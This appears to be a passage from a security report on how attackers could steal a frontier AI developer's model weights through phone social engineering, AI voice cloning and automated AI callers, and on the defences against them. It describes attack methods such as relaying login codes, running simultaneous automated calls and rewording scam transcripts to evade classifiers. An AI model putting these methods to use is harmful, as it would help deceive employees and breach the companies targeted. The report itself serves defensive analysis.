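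If an attacker calls 50 people and each independently has a 5 percent chance of complying, the chance that everyone refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the attacker has a 92 percent chance of success. If each person's chance of complying is 1 percent, the attacker's chance is still 39 percent. At 35 percent, the lowest rate in the IRS tests, five calls would give the attacker an 88 percent chance. At 5 percent, 32 calls are enough to exceed 80 percent. This helps explain how RAND's experts could give criminal groups odds of over 80 percent with social engineering without assuming that most employees are careless.

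#### When the calls are not independent

The results of real calls are linked, partly because the attacker usually tells everyone much the same story. If the story contains a mistake, such as the wrong name for the help desk, it will fail with most people. Suppose the story is equally likely to be a good one, which works on 9 percent of people, or a bad one, which works on 1 percent. The average success rate is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 50 calls falls from 92 to 69 percent. An attacker can recover some of this loss by changing the story after a few refusals.

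The people who are called can also warn others. Suppose that each person either complies, reports the call at once (with probability *r*) or does neither, and that the security team stops all further calls after the first report. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports is then

*p* / (*p* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *r*)^*n*]

The table uses *r* = 8%, about the share of employees who reported the IRS calls in 2007.

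| Chance that one person complies | At least one success in 50 independent calls | At least one success if the first report ends the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 11% |
| 5% | 92% | 38% |
| 35% | Over 99% | 81% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 88% |

Reporting helps most where few people do as the caller asks. If most people comply, the attacker will probably succeed on the first or second call, before there is anything to report.

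The last column is too favourable to the defender, because real reports take time and may go to the wrong place. At Arizona State University, the journalism school recognised the scam calls 2 hours and 45 minutes after they began, and emailed a warning to its own staff 4 hours and 28 minutes after they began. It did not tell the university's help desk, which was ready to take reports. A single live caller who spent ten minutes on each conversation could have spoken to 26 people before that email. At *p* = 5%, the caller would have a 74 percent chance of success. Several callers working at once would need less time.

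In the 2004 IRS test, some employees contacted the agency's security response centre while the calls were still going on. The agency warned all staff within two days of the end of the test, too late to have stopped a real attacker from making the same 100 calls. However, officials knew about the test beforehand and might have acted faster against a real attack.

Even a quick warning does not undo an attack that has already succeeded. At Co-op, the attackers began misusing the account about an hour after the reset. A report made after an attack succeeds is still valuable if it leads the security team to check who else received a call and lock the accounts of those who complied. This is possible only if people feel able to admit that they were deceived.

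### Tests at AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published the results of a social-engineering test on its own staff. Cathedral's test of Anthropic covered business software, not people. The compliance rate at a developer could therefore be 1 percent, 5 percent or much higher.

Engineers who build AI systems may be harder to fool than the average office worker, but the published tests offer little evidence either way because the IRS auditors left out the technical departments. An AI company also employs recruiters, assistants and sales staff, and an attacker can choose to call them instead.

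A developer has some reason to keep the details of its tests private, because they would show attackers which cover stories work. It could publish the overall results without that risk. The most useful would be how often its help desk resets a login for an impostor and how long the first report of a suspicious call takes to reach the security team.

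## What AI voice cloning changes for attacker and defender

Most of the callers in these incidents and tests were people using their own voices. An attacker can also use AI to copy a particular person's voice (voice cloning), to run the whole conversation in a voice that belongs to no real person, or to do a combination of the two. A clone helps when the person who answers would recognise the real voice, while an automated caller saves the attacker the cost of a human one.

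### How software copies a voice

An attacker needs a recording of a person to clone their voice. Jessica Barker of the security firm Cygenta says 12 seconds of audio, or even five, can be enough for a very convincing clone (quoted in Page, 2026, *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*). Well-known AI researchers and executives have given hours of interviews, so anyone can find samples of their voices. Recordings of less public people can be stolen. If Lapsus$ really has Mercor's interview videos, it has voice samples from many of the experts who train frontier models.

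The software then typically works in two stages:

1. An encoder turns the sample into a speaker representation, a list of numbers that describes how the person sounds whatever words they say. Two recordings of one person should give similar lists.
2. A speech generator takes this list and a text, and produces audio of that voice reading the text.

A common measure of how alike two voices are is the cosine similarity of their lists *a* and *b*:

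*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) matched each of 220 speakers with the most similar other speaker by comparing lists of 192 numbers that represent their voices. The matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher value means more similar voices.

A recorded message is the easiest way to use a voice clone, because nobody has to answer questions in the cloned voice. In January 2024, a political consultant sent a fake message from President Biden to an estimated tens of thousands of voters. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the audio for $150 with a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

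Imitating someone's voice is harder on a live call. One method, voice conversion, changes the sound of a human caller's voice while keeping the words and timing. The caller can sound like a colleague but still needs the skill to deceive someone. The other generates speech from text, which a person or a language model has to write during the call.

Software that uses a language model to hold a phone conversation must detect when the other person has stopped talking, transcribe what they said, write a reply and turn it into speech, and each step adds delay. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built such a system from commercial services (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). Its average delay was up to 2.1 seconds in three quarters of the calls and longer in the rest. People usually answer each other in a fraction of a second, so many listeners noticed. The system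 also interrupted people who paused, particularly when they were spelling out a password. Newer models that process and generate speech directly have removed much of this delay. OpenAI reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o in May 2024.

### When the voice matters

Help desk agents at a large company have usually never heard the employee whose login they are resetting, so a perfect clone of the employee's voice helps an attacker no more than any voice of plausible age, sex and accent. The callers who got Co-op's help desk to reset an account had to answer security questions.

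A voice clone is more useful when the target knows the person being imitated. An attacker could call an assistant in the voice of a research leader, or call an engineer in the voice of someone on a small IT team that the engineer talks to every week. A clone also helps against employees who know a voice, such as the chief executive's, only from company meetings. They would struggle to notice a slightly wrong phrase and may be reluctant to question a senior person.

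Voice-changing software can also help attackers who aren't imitating a particular person. A foreign intelligence service may have excellent hackers but few people who can pass as an American IT technician on the phone. Software that supplies fluent English and a local accent would remove this obstacle. The English-speaking criminals behind many recent calls never faced this obstacle, so their success without AI may understate how much the technology could help other attackers.

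### What listeners can hear

Barrington and colleagues tested 604 listeners on two abilities. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers from only two short recordings of each.

In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of that person, the median listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was only 11 percent, so a general tendency to answer "same" does not explain the result for clones.

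In the second test, 300 other people heard single clips and decided whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

The first test is closer to what an impostor needs, because the person answering a call is normally thinking about who is calling, not whether the voice is artificial. However, the listeners did not know the speakers and had just heard the real voice, whereas an employee on a workplace call has to judge the voice from memory, over a phone line. A longtime colleague may also notice odd phrasing that a stranger would miss. Most of the clips were short, averaging about five seconds, and listeners were better at spotting clones in longer ones.

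In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. The 16 clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds each, and each was about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery or a prize. Human speakers recorded half of the clips, and software produced the other half from the same scripts in stock voices that imitated no one.

The listeners classified 37.5 percent of the clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but the listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. The listeners' sensitivity, which measures how well they could tell the voices apart regardless of any tendency to favor one answer, was about zero, so they did about as well as people who guessed. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" was the most common answer, or tied for it, for six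 of the eight human clips.

Many listeners treated an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign of a real person, but the researchers had scripted these hesitations for both the human and the AI voices. The listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, about 41 percent of the total, still misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips.

The exact rate means little because the test used so few listeners and only two human and two artificial voices. Other results are mixed. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that people could tell real voices from AI-generated ones significantly better than chance. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports a study in which clones sounded as realistic as human recordings. These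 studies used different voices and asked different questions. Even at the 61 percent in the larger study, a company that relied on employees to recognize clones by ear would miss about four in ten.

Teaching employees to recognize cloned voices would not stop most of the known attacks, because the callers are human. An employee who has learned to listen for robotic speech may trust a human impostor more.

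### Callers run by AI

#### The ViKing experiment

Figueiredo and colleagues tested their automated calling system, ViKing, on 240 paid volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company, was given a sheet of company information and answered three phone calls. The volunteers did not know that software was calling them. Two calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed the address. In the other, ViKing asked for one of three secrets: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login or the secretary's social security number. ViKing used stock voices, so the experiment tested automation and not cloning.

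ViKing got the secret from 124 people, or 52 percent. The rate depended heavily on what the volunteers had heard beforehand.

| What the volunteers were told | Gave up the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also, the company has suffered attacks by phone and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

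The login was the hardest secret for ViKing to get. Posing as IT support, it succeeded in 35 of 80 attempts, compared with 49 of 80 for the chief executive's number, partly because the software handled spelled-out passwords poorly.

These rates can't be applied to a real company. The secrets were fictional, the volunteers had nothing to lose, and they had agreed to take part in studies that might deceive them. The warnings also came just before the calls, when people would remember them best. The fall from 77 to 33 percent is better evidence than any single rate, since all four groups faced the same artificial conditions.

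After learning that the callers were AI, 82 percent of the volunteers said they had noticed either at once or after a few exchanges. Some may have thought so only in hindsight. But if 82 percent did notice early and 52 percent gave up the secret, at least a third did both. People are used to automated calls from banks and couriers, so noticing that a caller is a machine does not necessarily make them refuse.

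#### Later systems

ViKing ran on a model from 2023, so its results may understate what an automated caller could do now. Current models hold a conversation far better, and newer systems have reduced ViKing's faults, which were slow replies, interruptions and a slightly mechanical voice. Researchers have continued to build such systems, and Bhatti and colleagues mention one from 2025, ScamAgent, which remembers the conversation and breaks a deceptive goal into smaller steps. But no one appears to have published a similar experiment on people with a 2025 or 2026 model.

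Criminals have begun using the technology. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform sold to criminals for $4,000 plus 10 percent of their profits. ATHR sends emails with fake security alerts and a phone number. When a recipient calls, a person or an AI agent answers, describes suspicious activity on the account and asks for a six-digit verification code. The platform also comes with fake login pages for eight brands, including Coinbase, Google and Microsoft.

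ATHR mostly targets people's accounts with well-known services, and Abnormal AI, which sells email security, gives no success rate for it. Still, the code ATHR's agent asks for is the same kind of second authentication factor that many companies use. Buyers also don't have to learn how to deceive people, as human callers do.

*ShinyHunters Calling* (Büyükkaya, 2025) reports that people linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used commercial AI calling services to automate calls to companies. They could choose the voice's sex and regional accent, and the software adapted its replies to what the target said. This is the most direct public report of AI callers in attacks on companies, but it doesn't identify an intrusion that an AI call made possible. It also reports that the group's leader said members of Scattered Spider made all the group's phishing calls, and that the leader recruited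 people with proven skill on the phone. The group would have had less reason to recruit them if its software could do the job as well.

### How persuasive an AI caller might be

Better evidence on current models comes from experiments in written persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

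In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Getting a donation is closer to an attacker's aim because the person has to act, not just change their mind.

Much of AI's advantage over human debaters would disappear on the phone. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. At a normal speaking rate, 294 words take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen to an IT technician for that long. Human callers also speak several times faster than the debaters typed, which would narrow the gap further.

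An AI that only ties with coached champion debaters is still highly persuasive, and it can run continuously and costs little to copy. Persuasion also depended on how many factual claims a speaker made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones, which would suit an attacker. Most of AI's effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but a caller who wants a login code needs the effect to last only a few minutes.

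The experiments provide no direct evidence about intrusion. Nobody asked the participants to break a workplace rule, and a small gift to charity is reasonable to agree to. An employee who is persuaded may still be unable to hand over a code because the company uses hardware keys.

### Illustration: what each success costs

Suppose that a call by a hired person costs $15 and works 6 percent of the time, while an automated call costs $0.50 and works 2 percent of the time. These are invented figures. The average cost of a success is the cost of a call divided by its success rate:

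- human caller: $15 / 0.06 = $250
- automated caller: $0.50 / 0.02 = $25

The automated caller is about a third as likely as a human caller to succeed on each call, but each success costs about a tenth as much. Its success rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent before the two cost the same per success. ViKing's calls were cheaper still, at about $0.39 each, or $0.50 to $1.16 per success depending on how much warning the volunteers had received.

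This difference could matter a lot to a criminal who will accept any victim, because calls that were not worth making become profitable. It matters much less to someone who wants a frontier model. Only a few companies have one, and a group as well funded as UNC6671 would hardly notice $250. An attacker seeking a frontier model cares more about succeeding before the target raises the alarm.

If calls are made one after another, a human caller is more likely to succeed than an automated one. Suppose again that 8 percent of people report the call at once and that the first report ends the attack. In a series of 50 calls, the human caller has about a 43 percent chance of success and the automated caller about 20 percent.

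Software, however, can make all 50 calls at once, before anyone has time to report one. If the calls are independent, the automated caller's chance of at least one success rises to 64 percent, for a total of $25. The real chance is somewhat lower, because identical calls tend to fail together. A criminal group could hire 50 people to do the same, but would have to find, train and trust them. Fifty simultaneous calls would attract attention immediately. The security team would then have to find and lock the stolen account before the attacker used it, and an automated attack could start right away.

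### Cloned voices in real attacks

#### Retool, 2023

Retool, an American company with a platform for building software, has given the clearest account of a cloned voice being used in a corporate intrusion. On 27 August 2023, several employees received text messages that appeared to come from the IT team, about a problem that could affect their health insurance. The company had recently announced a change to its login system, which made the messages more believable. One employee followed the link in the message and logged in on a fake page, which also asked for a second authentication factor.

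The attacker then phoned this employee, claiming to be a member of the IT team. Retool says the caller "deepfaked our employee's actual voice" and knew the office floor plan, the employee's colleagues and the company's internal processes. The employee grew more and more suspicious but gave the caller one more login code. The attacker used the code to add a device to the employee's single sign-on account.

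The attacker used that account to get into the employee's Google account, which held copies of the codes for other systems. With those codes, the attacker entered Retool's private network and internal administration tools, then took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry. The attack did not affect customers who ran Retool's software on their own machines, because those machines did not depend on Retool's cloud.

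Retool's account of the voice is plausible but hard to verify. The company published no recording or analysis, and didn't explain how it concluded that software had produced the voice. The conclusion may rest on the employee's memory, and a human mimic or someone with a similar voice could have sounded the same to the employee. Retool had little to gain by inventing the detail, although being fooled by a deepfake is less embarrassing than being fooled by an ordinary phone call.

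Even if the caller did use a voice clone, it is unclear whether they needed it to get the code. The employee had already typed a password into the fake page before the call, and the caller's knowledge of the office would have helped with any voice. The employee also became suspicious despite the familiar voice.

#### Fraud and impersonation

Companies have better evidence of voice cloning in payment fraud. PurePC's *Klonowanie głosu w przestępczości wymierzonej w firmy* (2026), a Polish overview of voice cloning in crimes against companies, covers the cases of the engineering firm Arup, the carmaker Ferrari and the advertising group WPP. In early 2024, an Arup employee in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with imitations of the finance chief and other colleagues. A Ferrari manager became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, and the caller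 hung up when the manager asked which book the executive had recently recommended.

These criminals wanted money rather than network access, but the cases show that a cloned voice can work in a live conversation and that the natural victim is someone who knows the voice. The Ferrari manager's question worked because the answer probably wasn't in any stolen file, whereas an employee number usually is.

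An impersonator may also want access. According to Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, the FBI warned in May 2025 that people were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages to build trust and then get into personal accounts. Because the senders used messages instead of live conversations, they avoided the problem of delay. An AI developer's staff could receive the same kind of message from a supposed executive, followed by a link.

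#### How common cloning is

A 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner found that 41 percent of chief information security officers had experienced at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake in the previous year. Kobie (2026) reports the survey in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, but Page gives the figure for deepfakes of any kind, not just voice calls. The incidents may include failed attempts.

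A more serious problem is that the officers may not have been able to tell whether a voice was cloned. Most employees don't record their calls, and the listeners in Bhatti's study often mistook real voices for artificial ones. A company that has heard a lot about deepfakes may blame one for a call made in a real voice, while another may never realise that a voice was cloned, so the 41 percent figure could be too high or too low.

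The well-documented intrusions of 2025 and 2026 did not need a voice clone. In a post about the campaign that tricked employees into approving an application, the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes Mandiant's description of voice phishing as "a live person steering the conversation". UNC6671 also hires people to make its calls. *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) linked AI with the August 2026 calls to hedge funds and banks. But the law firm Goodwin (2026), advising financial companies on what appears to be the same campaign, wrote that the entry point "may be low-tech".

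Attackers may have used cloned voices in some of these calls without anyone noticing, but the method also works without cloning, as many callers with ordinary voices have shown. A developer that prepared only for deepfakes would be unprepared for the more common attack, in which the caller doesn't use one.

### Detecting artificial calls

#### Illustration: how often an alarm is right

Software can look for traces of artificial speech that people miss. Suppose that a company receives 10,000 calls, of which 10 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 90 percent of the clones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine calls. It will then raise about 209 alarms:

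- 9 of the 10 cloned calls
- about 200 of the 9,990 genuine calls

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4 percent, are right. Genuine calls are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09 percent of genuine calls. At the rates Barrington and colleagues measured, human listeners would do much worse, catching 6 of the clones and suspecting more than 3,200 genuine callers.

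The detector's usefulness depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If it refuses every flagged call, it will turn away 200 real employees to stop 9 impostors. If it asks flagged callers for one more proof of identity, it will inconvenience about 2 percent of callers, which may be acceptable. Alarms would also be more reliable on a line that attackers target more often. If 10 of 100 calls about researchers' accounts were clones, about 83 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

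The detector can also do harm when it raises no alarm. In the example, it lets through one clone and every human impostor. An agent who sees a green light on the screen may then skip a question.

#### Detectors outside the laboratory

The 90 percent in the example may be generous. Developers usually test detectors on fakes that resemble those in the training data, but an attacker can use a newer speech generator. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online. For audio, the detectors scored 48 percent lower on a standard measure of separating fake from real than they had on earlier test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

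Those recordings came mainly from social media. Detection is harder on phone calls, because a phone line can remove high frequencies that a detector might use, and the software has to decide during the conversation. Barrington and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most detection methods worked only after the event and that live detection remained a significant technical challenge. Companies now sell live detection, but few customers have it. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that only 10 percent of security teams have defences built specifically against deepfakes. The figure comes from Pindrop, which sells such defences, and it is less worrying because detection is not the only way to stop an impostor.

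#### Detectors that read the words

A classifier can instead flag likely scams from a transcript of the call. This works against human callers as well as artificial ones. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) trained ten classifiers on transcripts of Korean scam calls and everyday conversations. The classifiers averaged 97.7 percent accuracy on ordinary test transcripts.

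The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the scam transcripts and add harmless small talk. Average accuracy fell to 81.4 percent. The weakest classifier fell to 64.5 percent, but the strongest still caught 95.9 percent. Each reworded transcript cost less than a cent and took about nine seconds to produce.

The two averages are not quite comparable, since the first covers scams and normal conversations and the second covers only scams. The classifiers were also simple and mainly counted words, so new wording was bound to confuse them. Above all, Li and colleagues did not test whether the reworded calls would still deceive a person. They used software to check that the meaning was similar, yet their published example turns a direct account of a bank fraud into vague talk about accounts and registration certificates. An attacker has to evade the classifier and still persuade the listener, and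 rewording that helps with evasion may make the call less persuasive.

Detecting a scam call also does little good unless the person on the phone acts on the warning. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated scam call in five stages, received different kinds of AI warning, and said after each stage whether they thought the call was a scam. A company could run the same test with its own help desk, where agents under pressure may learn to dismiss warnings.

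### What defenders gain

The technology that makes calls cheap for attackers also lets defenders run tests cheaply. At ViKing's cost per call, a company could test 1,000 employees for about $390. It could try several stories and repeat the test every few months, instead of relying on one exercise a year with a handful of human callers. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest using their system for awareness training, and their results show that clear warnings can help. The effect may fade, as it seems to have done at the IRS, but repeated tests would let the company measure how quickly.

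The help desk is the most valuable target for such tests. A company could have software call it every week with a plausible story and count how often staff reset a login without the required proof. The company should tell staff that tests happen and treat a failure as a reason to fix the procedure, because otherwise they will have a reason to hide their mistakes.

Software can also check what agents do in real calls. Clorox used its call transcripts in a lawsuit, long after the damage. A language model could read every help-desk transcript within minutes of the call and flag each reset that lacked a verification step. This is easier than recognising a lie, because the model only has to compare the agent's actions with a written procedure, and an attacker's clever wording makes little difference if a required step is missing.

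Automated screening can handle the simplest calls before they reach a person. It can reject a known scam number, limit how many resets one caller can request, or detect that 50 employees have received similar calls within a minute. That last check would weaken the simultaneous attack in the cost illustration. But screening works only on lines the company can monitor, and UNC6671 often calls employees' personal phones. Goodwin advises companies to train staff specifically for such calls and give them a clear place to report the calls.

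### Which checks survive

Voice cloning makes it unsafe to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. This habit is strongest in small teams, where asking a colleague for proof would seem rude. Cloning also undermines software that identifies callers by voice, because the software compares the same features that a clone is built to copy. Most other checks either already had the same weakness or do not depend on the voice.

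| Check | Effect of a cloned voice |
|---|---|
| Recognising a colleague's or manager's voice | Defeated in many cases, since most listeners accept a good clone |
| Matching the caller to a stored voiceprint | Weakened, because the clone imitates the features being compared |
| Judging whether the caller sounds human | Little change, because human impostors always passed |
| Asking for an employee number or start date | No change, because an attacker with stolen records can already answer |
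| Ringing the employee back on a number already on file | Intact, unless the attacker also controls that phone |
| Requiring a hardware key at login | Intact, because the key responds to the web address and not to the caller |

The last two checks are the ones that would also have worked against an impostor without a cloned voice, so a company that adopts them doesn't need to know whether the caller was a person, a clone or a language model.

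## Controls that still work after someone has been deceived

Even trained staff sometimes believe an impostor, and a careful vendor can still lose its customers' access tokens, so a developer needs controls that still work after either happens. To steal the weights after a phone call or a vendor breach, an attacker has to log in, move from office software to the machines that hold the model, and copy out a very large file. The developer can put a control at each step.

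### At the login

Passkeys on a phone or computer and separate hardware keys both usually follow a standard called WebAuthn, which works like this:

1. When an employee registers with a site, the device creates a pair of matching numbers. It keeps the private one and sends the public one to the site. The pair belongs to that site's web address only.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
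3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it has one, and the employee touches or unlocks the device, it signs the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature against the public number.

If a caller sends an employee to a copy of the login page, the attacker can fetch a challenge from the real site and relay it to the employee's browser through the copy. But the browser also passes the copy's address to the authentication device, which has no key for that address and therefore doesn't sign the challenge. The employee also has no code to read out to the caller, even if they believe the whole story.

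NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the US standards agency's current rules for logging in to government systems. NIST calls a login phishing-resistant only if it keeps valid login data from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. No typed code qualifies, because nothing connects the code to the page where the employee types it.

In 2022, attackers texted Cloudflare staff a link to a copy of the company's login page, and three employees typed in their passwords. According to Cloudflare, the attackers still couldn't log in, because the real page required a hardware key.

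The protection disappears if the real site also accepts a weaker login method. Companies often keep login codes enabled for people who forget their key, and the copied page can then ask for a code instead. *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues, 2025), Google's guide to defending against UNC6040, recommends phishing-resistant logins for everyone who uses business software online, with no exceptions for important applications.

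Where the private key is stored also matters. Many passkeys sync through a cloud account so that they survive the loss of a phone, and whoever takes over that account may get the passkeys too. Retool's intruder similarly found copies of login codes in an employee's Google account. A hardware key never releases its private key, and NIST requires keys of this kind at its highest assurance level.

A key protects only the login. Afterwards the site recognises the browser by a cookie, a small file that works like a token, and malicious software on the laptop can copy it. NIST mentions an emerging remedy in which the browser has to prove that it holds a secret key instead of just presenting the cookie.

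### At recovery

An impostor who persuades a help desk agent to replace a key can log in to the genuine site with a valid key, bypassing all of these protections.

NIST's rules leave part of this gap open. NIST sorts logins into three levels, but an account at the top level usually needs no stronger recovery than one at the middle level. People who originally proved their identity in person under the strictest procedure must pass a biometric comparison, but everyone else needs only a password and one recovery code, which may arrive by text message. A caller who can get an employee to type a password and read out a code could apparently get through this process too.

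Adding a device has a similar weakness. The company must demand a login that matches either the strongest one the account has or the one the new device will provide, whichever is weaker. An attacker who has relayed a password and a code could add another middle-level device to an account that also has a hardware key. NIST requires a separate notice to the account's owner, but UNC6671's cover story would give the owner a reason to ignore it. A developer can close this gap by requiring the existing hardware key before anyone adds a device.

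#### Checking who is asking

ElAhdan and colleagues want help desk agents to start a video call, have the employee hold a badge or official photo ID next to their face, and compare both with the company's own photo. They call this the most reliable method. It stops a caller who has only a voice and a stolen HR file. But the criminals in the Arup case faked a video call, and the software has improved since. The guide's fallback for people without video is a selfie with the ID and a handwritten date and time, which looks even weaker because image generators can produce such pictures. Meeting in person avoids both problems, but remote staff would have to travel.

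For high-risk requests, such as replacing a second proof, the guide adds a call back to the number on file or a confirmation from the employee's manager. Calling back works because faking the number on an incoming call doesn't redirect the outgoing one. Calling back fails if the attacker has persuaded the phone company to move the employee's number to another phone, or has got someone to change the number on file. A help desk can reduce the second risk by refusing to rely on a recently changed number.

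A manager's confirmation helps only if the manager finds out something the agent doesn't know, which the managers in the 2004 IRS test failed to do. A manager can do this by calling the employee or walking over to their desk, but clicking "approve" on a phone between meetings adds very little.

The guide has a separate rule for callers who claim to work for a vendor. The agent should hang up, call the company's account manager at that vendor on a number already on file, and do nothing until that person confirms the request.

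#### Waiting

A waiting period before an account reset gives the real employee time to object. NIST accepts that account recovery may involve long waits, and requires a notice to every phone number and email address stored for notifications. If Co-op's help desk had held the reset for a day and notified the account's owner, the owner could have stopped it.

This fails when the owner isn't reading messages, or when an attacker with access to the mailbox deletes them. An attacker may prefer a target who is on holiday. ElAhdan and colleagues therefore tell agents to check the calendar and normally refuse requests from anyone marked as away.

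In-person account recovery is slow, so a locked-out engineer loses a day's work. A spare hardware key kept at home prevents most lockouts, and NIST advises giving people at least two means of logging in for this reason. With fewer lockouts, a developer can require in-person recovery for the few people who can reach the weights. It can also remove the general help desk's power to reset those people's accounts, so that even a convincing phone call to the desk cannot get one reset.

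### At the vendor

A hardware key doesn't stop a properly logged-in employee from approving a malicious application. Salesforce customers can take that decision away from employees by blocking every application that an administrator hasn't approved, a setting that ElAhdan and colleagues recommend. They also advise letting only a few users keep the permission that bulk-export tools such as Data Loader require. Under these settings, an employee who follows the UNC6040 caller's instructions exactly should only get an error message.

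An approved list does not help, however, when an attacker steals an approved vendor's tokens. Drift's customers, for example, had deliberately connected it to Salesforce. In such cases, protection has to come from limits on the tokens themselves.

#### Making a stolen token less useful

A token should give access to as little as possible. ElAhdan and colleagues say that a key should not open a company's whole cloud storage if the program needs only one folder. A chatbot that adds new sales contacts doesn't need to read old support cases. If Drift's tokens had not given access to those cases, thieves could not have searched them for passwords.

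A token should also expire soon after it is issued. The guide recommends replacing permanent keys, where possible, with temporary ones that the cloud provider issues when a program needs them. The longer-lived refresh token is the weak point. NIST warns that refresh and access tokens can both remain valid long after the user has left the application. Removing an application from the approved list may also leave its tokens working, so an administrator has to revoke them at the same time.

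Restricting a token to the vendor's network addresses stops a thief from using it elsewhere. Okta reported that such a restriction blocked an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce records, during the same attack that harmed hundreds of other companies. Few other controls have such direct evidence that they work. The restriction doesn't help if the thief can send requests from inside the vendor's network.

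A stronger version binds the token to one client, the program that received it. The client holds a private key and must prove that it has the key each time it presents the token, much as a passkey does at login. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. But if the vendor stores the private key next to the token, a thief will probably get both. Keeping the key in protected hardware prevents the key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the vendor's server can still have the server sign requests.

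#### Noticing the theft

These limits don't prevent all theft, so someone has to watch for it. The guide gives an example alarm, meant to be adjusted, that triggers when a program makes 50 requests and receives 100 megabytes or more within an hour. Another triggers when there is a large export within ten minutes of a suspicious new application getting access. A patient thief can stay under any fixed threshold, but then needs longer to take the same data.

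Customers may lack the logs needed for such alarms. ElAhdan and colleagues note that most of Salesforce's security logs require a paid add-on, and that its live event stream keeps events for only about three days. A Drift customer that had neither bought the add-on nor saved the events elsewhere would have had far fewer records to search.

#### Keeping secrets out of chats and tickets

The support cases that Cloudflare lost contained some of its own tokens. ElAhdan and colleagues recommend keeping all such credentials in a dedicated store and scanning code and shared files for any stored outside it. Some scanners can also test whether a key they find still works, so staff know which to replace first.

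A developer can scan its chat program and ticket system in the same way. Scanners recognise keys mainly by their format, so they may miss a password in a screenshot or one that looks like an ordinary word. Short-lived credentials help here too, because a thief gains nothing from a month-old key in a ticket if it expired the day it was issued.

#### Contractors' devices and contracts

A developer can refuse connections from any device it doesn't manage. The guide suggests checking that the device has a certificate from the company, an up-to-date operating system and working security software. A device check stopped the attacker in the Health-ISAC case. For contractors, the developer would need to send laptops or provide a remote desktop that it controls. Device checks would not have exposed the workers in Christina Chapman's laptop farm, who were using the companies' own machines.

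Contract terms can shorten waits such as OpenAI's after the Mixpanel theft, though they can't prevent a breach. A useful clause would require the vendor to send a first notice within a day or so of first suspecting a breach, and to list the customer's tokens immediately, even before it knows whether anyone took them. The customer could then revoke the tokens the same day. Such a clause doesn't help while the vendor is unaware of the breach, as Salesloft apparently was for months.

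At SL3, RAND would go further and require any supplier whose staff, software or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. Few small software vendors could meet that standard, so in practice the rule limits which vendors a developer connects to anything important.

### Between office systems and the weights

An attacker who gets past all of these controls has the access of an ordinary employee. The developer can prevent that access from reaching the weights by putting the machines that hold them on a separate network with separate accounts. The login for email and Slack then doesn't work on the training cluster, and an engineer needs a second account with its own hardware key to work there. Similar separation limited the damage at Co-op.

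The usual weakness is whatever connects the two sides. An engineer may use one laptop for both, so malicious software that arrives by email can reach the cluster once the engineer opens the protected connection. New code also has to enter the cluster, and separating logins would not have kept out the altered LiteLLM, which would have come in with a routine update. RAND recommends that code with access to the weights use as little outside software as possible. Allowing the cluster to send data only to a short list of addresses also makes it harder for an attacker to get stolen credentials out.

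#### Few people, and limits on what they can do

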